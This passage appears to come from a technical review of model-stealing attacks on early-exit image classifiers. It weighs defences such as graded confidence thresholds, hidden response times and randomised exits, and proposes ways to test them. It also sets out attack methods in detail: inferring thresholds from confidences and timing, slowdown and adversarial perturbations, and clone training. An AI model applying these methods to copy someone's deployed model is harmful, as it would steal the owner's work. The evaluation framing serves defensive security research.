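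Knowing the exits improved the copies' accuracy much less. In Li and colleagues' table, an earlier attack called KnockOff, which ignores the exits, produced a more accurate copy in six of the twelve comparisons, although they write that their copies always came closest to the victim's accuracy.

They did not test the defence of Luan and colleagues, whose heads treat OOD images very differently. Training the heads this way changes which images leave at each exit but not how long each exit takes, so the timing step should still work. The later steps might fail because the attacker would be training the copy on deliberately misleading answers. The attacker could also find it hard to detect the second exit with unrelated photographs if fewer than 1% of them leave there, as in the published exit distribution.

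Li and colleagues' attacker already has the victim's probabilities and a nearly perfect record of which exit each input took. The attacker could easily estimate each exit's threshold by taking the lowest confidence among the inputs that left there, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on a network with graded thresholds.

### Returning less information

The simplest countermeasure is to return only the top class. The attacker may still be able to infer the exit from the response time, but can't use the lowest confidence or the jumps in confidence to find the thresholds. Honest customers would lose the probabilities too, which some need to decide which cases to send to a person. The change would also do little to stop copying on CIFAR-10, where the hard-label attack already works better.

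Rounding the reported confidence makes the thresholds harder to discover but gives customers less information. With two decimals, a lowest reported confidence of 0.92 still places the threshold between 0.915 and 0.925, which is precise enough for most purposes. With one decimal, thresholds of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 all give a lowest reported confidence of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.96 gives 1.0. The attacker then learns only whether a threshold is above or below 0.95, but customers can't distinguish a confidence of 0.951 from one of 0.999. Repeating the query doesn't help the attacker, because the same image always produces the same rounded value.

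### Hiding the time

The operator can hold every answer until the slowest possible query would have finished. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* calls this perfect for privacy but inefficient, because customers no longer get faster answers. Judging by Luan and colleagues' timing test on CIFAR-10, customers would wait at least 58% longer. The operator could still save computation by working on other queries while it holds finished answers. Even constant timing may not hide the exit from everyone, since *GATEBLEED* (2025) found that a power-saving feature of some processors can reveal which path an input took when both paths take equally long.

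TimeGuard, a version that slows the network less, adds a random delay to each answer. It derives the delay from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same delay, and an attacker can't remove it by sending the image repeatedly and averaging the response times. In the 2022 tests, some settings removed the advantage that the privacy attack gained from knowing the exit, while keeping the network fairly fast.

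Random delays can only lengthen a response, so any answer that arrives before the second exit could have finished must come from the first. Suppose the exits are 3 milliseconds apart and the delays follow the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. An attacker who can measure times precisely can then identify 45% of the first exit's answers with certainty, which is more than enough to find its threshold. The later exits are better protected because delayed answers from earlier exits can arrive at the same times as theirs.

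Hiding the response time also doesn't remove the jumps in the pooled confidences, so an operator who returns exact probabilities can't keep the thresholds secret through timing measures alone.

### Randomising the exits and thresholds

Tian and colleagues tested a rule under which an input that passes an exit's threshold leaves with probability $p$ and otherwise continues through the network. Lowering $p$ weakened their privacy attack but also made the network slower. The rule wouldn't hide the thresholds from an attacker who made more queries, because every answer from an exit would still have a confidence at or above that exit's threshold.

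It could also weaken the defence against copying. If an OOD image passes all four thresholds and $p$ is 0.5, it gets past all four heads one time in sixteen. An attacker who repeats the query would eventually receive the original classifier's answer, which the defence is supposed to withhold.

Kannan and colleagues found that choosing exits purely at random greatly reduced accuracy. Their better version still chooses at random but favours the exit that confidence would suggest. In networks with two exits, it hid the predictions about as well as purely random exits did and was more accurate at over 90% of the exit rates they tested. They also tried a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that inputs from every class exit early about equally often. This reduced the leak and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but they proved that it does not guarantee privacy. For both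 methods, they assumed that the attacker knows the exit rule, following the principle in cryptography that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Another option is to draw a new threshold for each query, for example uniformly between 0.88 and 0.92 at the first exit, so that there is no single value to discover. The lowest confidences among answers from that exit still reveal the bottom of the range, and the attacker can estimate the rest by sending images with different confidences repeatedly and counting how often each one leaves there. Customers could also get different answers when they send the same photograph twice. Deriving the threshold from the image and a secret key, as TimeGuard does with its delays, would make the answers consistent. The attacker could still learn the range but would not know the exact threshold for a new image.

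## Whether an attacker needs to know the thresholds, and how to test it

An attacker who knows only the range the thresholds come from can often do without the exact values. Luan and colleagues search for thresholds between 0.85 and 1. If an input's confidence stays below 0.85 at the exits the attacker wants it to pass and rises above 0.99 at the exit where the attacker wants it to stop, it will take that route under almost any thresholds in the range. An attacker who doesn't know the thresholds therefore needs some extra margin, which matters only if the attacker has little control over the confidences.

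### The margin argument

To make an input leave at exit $k$ without knowing the thresholds, an attacker can aim for

$$c_j < 0.85 \ \text{ for every } j < k, \qquad c_k > 0.99$$

where $c_j$ is the confidence at exit $j$. The input passes the earlier exits because no threshold in the range is below 0.85. It stops at exit $k$ unless the threshold there is above 0.99. Later thresholds make no difference, since the input never reaches them.

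An input aimed at the third exit in this way leaves the classifier at that exit under about 94% of the 65,536 possible sets of thresholds. In all the other sets, the third threshold is 1, which practically switches that exit off.

Someone copying the model has an easier task, since an input only has to pass all four heads to get the original classifier's answer. Confidence below 0.85 at every head is enough for any thresholds in the range. With soft-label access, the attacker can also confirm some of the successes, because any answer with confidence below 0.85 must come from the original classifier.

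The extra margin is easiest to measure in log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. This rises by 1 when the top class's logit rises by 1 and the other logits stay the same. For the default thresholds, an attacker who doesn't know them needs these extra changes:

| Exit | Threshold | Extra fall to reach 0.85 | Extra rise to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
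| 4 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.42 |

For example, an attacker who knew the third threshold could let an input pass at a confidence of just under 0.94. An attacker who didn't know it would have to lower the top logit by about one more unit.

An attacker facing an unknown uniform threshold from the same range would need the same two targets, so grading doesn't make this attack harder. Grading could still help if the attacker can learn a uniform threshold exactly but can't learn four different ones, because the attacker would then need the margin only against graded thresholds. The benefit of grading is limited to how much harder that margin makes the attack.

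The operator could increase the margin by choosing thresholds from a wider range. If the thresholds could be as low as 0.5, an attacker would have to lower the log-odds at the third exit by an extra 2.75 instead of 1.02. But this works only if the operator sometimes uses low thresholds, which send more customers' images to the weak shallow heads.

### What the attacker has to control

The margin argument assumes that the attacker can influence the confidence at each exit. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate these confidences and adjust an image to change them. Without a copy, an attacker can train a substitute, perhaps a multi-exit one like those of Li and colleagues, and hope that images adjusted on it have the same effect on the real network.

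The best counterargument is that an attacker who uses a public interface may have neither the model nor a good substitute. The interface returns only the answer from one exit, not the confidences at the earlier exits. A substitute trained on the defended network's answers also learns from misleading labels. Because neighbouring exits share most of their layers, an attacker may find it hard to keep confidence low at one exit and raise it at the next.

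An attacker doesn't need to steer each input precisely to copy a model, although this is a good objection to the idea that precise steering is possible. The attacker can send many inputs and keep the answers that seem to come from the original classifier. In the published exit distribution, 8.84% of attack queries reached that classifier without being steered. If a poor substitute only doubled this share, the attacker would get about 3.5 million undefended answers from 20 million queries.

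### Evidence from slowdown attacks

Slowdown attacks alter inputs so that an early-exit network runs more of its layers. *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called DeepSloth, which makes small changes to an image to push the class probabilities at every early exit towards being equal. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a confidence of 0.10, far below any sensible threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know the thresholds.

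They scored each network's use of its early exits from 0, when no image stops early, to nearly 1, when most images stop very early. In the main tests the attacker knew the whole network and could change each pixel by at most 3% of its range. Hong and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways, allowing a relative accuracy loss of up to 5% (strict) or 15% (lax). These are the scores on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Thresholds | No attack | Separate change for each image | Same change for all images |
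|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Strict | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16 | Lax | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| MobileNet | Strict | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| MobileNet | Lax | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The thresholds made almost no difference when the attacker could tailor the change to each image. They mattered more against the weaker attack, which had to use the same change for every image. Under that attack, the lax thresholds preserved most of the early exits because images could still clear them. This fits the margin argument, although Hong and colleagues did not compare graded with uniform thresholds.

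A modified version of the attack kept VGG-16's accuracy at 81% while the score fell to 0.02. The altered images therefore passed nearly all the early exits, and the network still recognised most of them. This matters if an attacker is trying to copy the classifier, because its answers are more useful for that when they are right.

Hong and colleagues also found that attacks designed only to cause errors can make a network stop earlier. One such attack raised a 56-layer network's score from 0.52 to 0.82 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 1%. The early heads were confident about the wrong class. An attacker with full access can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it, but these experiments didn't combine the two by lowering confidence at some exits and raising it at a chosen later one.

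The attack was weaker when the attacker had to use a substitute model. A substitute of the same type, trained on part of the victim's training data, lowered VGG-16's score from 0.77 to between 0.43 and 0.66. A substitute trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered it to 0.63, as did an MSDNet substitute. But images altered using VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, whose score fell from 0.89 to 0.87. An attack using a substitute can therefore work without the thresholds, but not reliably.

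Nobody seems to have tried this on heads trained the way Luan and colleagues propose. Their shallow heads learn to be confident about OOD images, which could make it harder for an attacker to push those images past these heads.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, gave only partial protection. It raised VGG-16's score under attack from 0.01 to about 0.33, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89% to about 72%, and the score without an attack fell to between 0.53 and 0.61. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose queries continue past the early exits unusually often. This could work for Luan and colleagues' network, where only 1.5% of ID inputs reach the original classifier. An account with 18% of its queries reaching that classifier would stand out, unless the attacker disguised the pattern.

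*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews slowdown attacks on many kinds of system. They write that attackers can cancel the savings of early-exit networks by steering inputs onto paths that need more computation. Such an attack may leave the prediction unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may miss it. They propose a work budget, which limits how much computation an input can trigger. Gu also co-wrote the early-exit defence.

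An early-exit network already limits the computation per input, since no input can use more than all of its layers and heads. The bigger problem in this defence is the undefended final answer. Luan and colleagues could withhold that answer by letting the fourth head classify everything that reaches it. Very few ID inputs would then get their label from a different classifier, and the change would work with any thresholds.

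### Controlling one exit without the others

In *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, Haque and Yang (2023) tested whether an attacker could affect the exits separately. Their attack tries to make every early exit predict a different class from the final classifier, while leaving the final answer unchanged. The attacker has full access to the network. It succeeded on these shares of images:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
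|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 11% | 97% |
| ResNet-56 | 81% | 96% |

Two ordinary attacks succeeded on at most 2% of images, because they made no attempt to preserve the final answer.

Haque and Yang think the low CIFAR-10 figures are due to close links between exits. In MobileNet, for example, only two layers separate the last two exits, and the attack usually failed to make those two exits give different outputs. They conclude that adding exits could make a network more robust, although they infer this from differences between three networks. If they are right, the number and position of the exits matter more than their thresholds.

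In Luan and colleagues' ResNet-34, a whole group of layers separates each head from the next, which should make it easier for an attacker to control the heads separately. But the fourth head uses the same features as the original classifier, so an attacker may find it hard to make that head unsure while keeping the original classifier confident. The undefended answers that reach the attacker could therefore be mostly uncertain. Such answers contain less information about the top class but still show how the classifier divides its probability among the classes.

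The attack transferred poorly between networks. On CIFAR-10, 73% to 89% of the transferred images left the new network's final answer unchanged, but those images changed the predictions at only 0.7 to 2.3 early exits on average. This supports the objection that black-box attackers lack precise control.

In another experiment, a cruder attack still made many images exit later. The attacker trained an ordinary network without early exits on the target's answers and altered images with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, about 35% of the altered images left the target at least two exits later than before, although the attacker used no thresholds and wasn't trying to change the exit. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can discard the failures.

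### OOD detectors and altered images

Attacks on ordinary OOD detectors also work without the threshold. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that operators can add to an already trained classifier. They altered ID images so that the classifier got them wrong, then measured whether the detectors could separate the altered images from the originals. These are AUROCs for projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

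| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.9995 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means almost every altered image scored as more familiar than almost every original. Any energy threshold that accepted 95% of the originals would also have accepted essentially all the altered images, so keeping the threshold secret or choosing it more carefully would not have helped.

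The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data, allowing for how the features vary together. As a detector, it performed well against PGD, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.49 against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Lorenz and colleagues therefore describe the two Mahalanobis-based detectors as partially robust, but call the performance of all 16 detectors inadequate.

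These attacks targeted only the classifier, and the high familiarity scores were a side effect. An attacker who also targeted the detector could probably do better. But the attacks relied on full access to the classifier, and none of the 16 detectors used early exits, so the figures don't apply directly to a public interface with exit heads.

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for a detector. The first uses strong attacks, and the second uses larger models and more realistic images. At the third, the detector's designers consider how an attacker might get around it, and at the fourth they test it against adaptive attacks. Lorenz and colleagues don't regard the fourth level as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors in general, but it is harder to leave out when the detector is meant to stop theft.

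Luan and colleagues argue against defences based on detection, writing that attackers can easily bypass OOD detectors. Their own heads also treat ID and OOD inputs differently. The heads don't display a warning, but an attacker who can make them treat an OOD input as ID should still get a better answer. The same criticism therefore applies to this defence until a test shows otherwise.

### How earlier detectors failed

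Researchers had similar hopes for detection in the first years of work on adversarial images. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that altered inputs must differ statistically from the training data and that a defender could use this difference to detect them. One of their methods compared a batch of inputs with the training data and could often recognise a batch of 50 altered ones. To detect individual altered inputs, they trained the classifier to assign them to an extra class.

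The extra class caught over 80% of altered inputs on two of three datasets. It caught few on the third, but attackers had to make changes 150% larger to mislead the classifier. A footnote in the final version of the paper says that newer attacks, which use optimisation to search for an altered input and take more computation, could defeat the approach. The detector had learned to recognise inputs produced by existing attacks, so an attacker who searched differently could avoid it.

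Some researchers then combined several weak detectors, hoping that an attacker would struggle to evade all of them at once. He, Wei and colleagues examined three combined defences in 2017 and found that an attacker who knew the design could defeat each one with small changes to the images. Several checks are not necessarily much harder to pass than one, because the attacker can search for an image that passes all of them.

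Luan and colleagues' argument about predicting every threshold at once has the same form. But an attacker who can calculate or estimate the confidences learns separately from each exit how far the input is from its target.

### Queries that look like the training data

Attackers don't need to steer OOD inputs if they can send inputs that resemble the training data. Cheng and colleagues object to OOD-based defences for this reason. They argue that large models now learn from broad public data, and that an attacker may have a similarly broad collection. An attacker with a limited number of queries also has a reason to choose relevant images. They conclude that separating these queries from honest ones can become unreliable or impossible.

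The thresholds hardly matter for queries that resemble the training data. The network can't distinguish an attacker's photograph of a cat from a customer's, so it sends both through the same exit and returns the same answer. An attacker with images like the training data would get labels about as accurate as the customers'. Any defence that keeps its answers accurate for customers has this weakness to some extent, although it can still make the probabilities less informative.

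Cheng and colleagues also give a bound on how well a clone's success on the attacker's queries carries over to real inputs:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(f,g) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(f,g) \right| \le 2\rho L\, W(P,Q)$$

Here $\ell(f,g)$ is the disagreement between the victim $f$ and the clone $g$, $P$ is the distribution of real inputs, and $Q$ is the distribution of the attacker's queries. The constants $L$ and $\rho$ limit how quickly the models and the loss can change. $W(P,Q)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the queries must be moved to turn them into real inputs. If the queries have the same distribution as real inputs, this distance is zero, and the clone agrees with the victim as well on real inputs as it does on the queries.

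Cheng and colleagues present the bound as support for making the attacker's synthetic images less realistic. The support is weak because the upper limit on disagreement can grow with distance without the disagreement itself growing. The bound is more informative when the distance is zero, and that case favours the attacker.

They train their own defence, MISLEADER, to stay close to the original model on ordinary images while making a clone of it less accurate. It doesn't try to recognise OOD queries. During training, they simulate the attacker's queries by cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. In a test with real query images from a distribution similar to the training data, clone accuracy fell from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. The comparison leaves out the early-exit network, so it doesn't measure how much their objection matters for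 that defence. They also leave adaptive attacks for future work.

Luan and colleagues' JBDA test is the closest available evidence for the early exits, but its altered images may have looked partly OOD. Sending many unaltered ID photographs would be a more direct test.

The exits might even help an attacker who doesn't know the thresholds find suitable images. Suppose 10% of a large collection of web photographs resembles the training data (ID-like). If the photographs follow the published exit distribution, 86.7% of the ID-like ones leave at the second or third exit, compared with 9.9% of the others. If an attacker could recognise those two exits from the response time and kept only the images that left there, 49% of them would be ID-like. The published figures for OOD inputs come from synthetic queries, so the exits might separate real photographs less well.

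### A defence broken by changing one step

The recent failure of another defence against copying is relevant to how Luan and colleagues tested theirs. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed a defence against cryptanalytic extraction, which tries to recover a network's exact parameters instead of training an approximate clone. The attacker looks for inputs where a single neuron switches on or off, because the change in the output there reveals the neuron's weights. The defence trains neurons to have similar weights, so that several should switch together and hide one another's contributions. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

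Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, checked this explanation and found that neurons rarely switched together. They tested six small digit networks at the points the attack had found. With the smallest steps, no probe made two neurons switch together. With somewhat larger steps, this happened in one network, in 15 of 301,632 probes.

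The information the attack needed was available, but the attack failed at a later stage, when it grouped measurements that seemed to belong to the same neuron. It accepted a match when a few of the weights agreed. Similar neurons often met that condition, so the attack mixed up their measurements. Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the available weights. Recovery of the protected first layer rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most about 2 in 10 million.

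This result isn't direct evidence about early exits, because the networks were small, the attacker could see exact numerical outputs, and the attack recovered weights instead of copying answers. But Luan and colleagues' comparison of thresholds also used an existing attack without changing it, and as Wu and colleagues point out, the failure of an unchanged attack doesn't show that an adapted one would fail. Wu and colleagues test the claimed mechanism separately from the final result, and their method would work for graded thresholds too.

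### How to test graded thresholds

A test of the security claim has to separate the effect of grading from the effects of stricter thresholds and a different number of false alarms. A laboratory can train the heads once and use them for every setting:

| Setting | Thresholds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | The published default |
| Uniform, same mean | 0.93 at every exit | Matches the average threshold |
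| Uniform, same false-alarm rate | 0.90 at every exit | Matches the share of ID inputs at the first exit |
| Reversed | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | Tests the rising order |
| Random order | For example 0.94, 0.90, 0.96, 0.92 | Tests unequal values without a pattern |

No uniform setting matches the graded one on both the mean and the false-alarm rate, so the test needs two uniform settings, one to match each. If a false alarm means an ID input that leaves at the first exit, only the first threshold affects the rate, and the matching uniform value is 0.90. If the operator also treats other exits as suspicious, the laboratory would have to find the matching value on held-out ID images. The laboratory should also report the victim's accuracy for every setting, since a setting that appears safer may simply give customers worse answers.

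The attacker should know the architecture, the training loss and the range of possible thresholds. In half of the runs, the laboratory would also disclose the exact thresholds. The advantage of keeping a setting $r$ secret is then

$$S(r) = A_{\text{disclosed}}(r) - A_{\text{secret}}(r)$$

where $A$ is the clone's accuracy. Luan and colleagues' argument predicts that $S$ is larger for graded thresholds than for uniform ones. Suppose disclosure raises clone accuracy from 60% to 68% with graded thresholds, but only from 66% to 67% with uniform ones. Secrecy is then worth 8 points in the graded setting and 1 point in the uniform setting, which would support the claim. If disclosure made little difference in either case, the margin argument would be the more likely explanation, provided that the attack was capable of using the thresholds at all.

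To check that, the laboratory could tell one attacker which exit answered each query. If even this attacker's clone were no better than one trained by the ordinary attack, the method would not be exploiting the exits, so its failure would not be evidence about the thresholds.

The test should also let the attacker use response times, with delays typical of a real network connection. For comparison, some runs should return every answer after the same delay. Anyone deploying graded thresholds needs to know whether they help only when the operator hides the response time.

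The laboratory can test the margin argument with less work before it trains any clones. It would give the attacker 10,000 images and measure the share that takes the intended exit, once when the attacker knows the thresholds and once when the attacker aims for 0.85 and 0.99. The standard error of the difference would be at most 0.7 percentage points. The laboratory should repeat the test with full access to the network, with a good substitute and with a poor one, because the margin should lower the attacker's success rate more as the attacker's control gets weaker.

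The comparison of clones needs far more repetition. Detecting a single gap of 2.6 points in clone accuracy takes roughly 12 runs per setting. The test of secrecy compares two gaps, which doubles this to about 24 runs in each of four groups, or 96 clones and 1.9 billion queries at the CIFAR-10 budget. The queries go to the laboratory's own model, so they mostly require computing time. Using the same random starting points in every group could reduce the noise, and a newer attack that needs fewer queries could greatly reduce the computing time.

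The laboratory should choose the strongest attack for each setting from one set of runs and measure it again on fresh ones, so that a lucky run doesn't decide the result. The attacks should include some that ignore the thresholds, such as a hard-label attack, which uses only the top class, or one that sends unaltered ID photographs. The laboratory should compare settings by the highest clone accuracy that any attack achieves. If the best threshold-based attack reached 65% and the hard-label attack still reached about 76%, graded thresholds would not reduce what an attacker could steal, even if they made the threshold-based attack harder.
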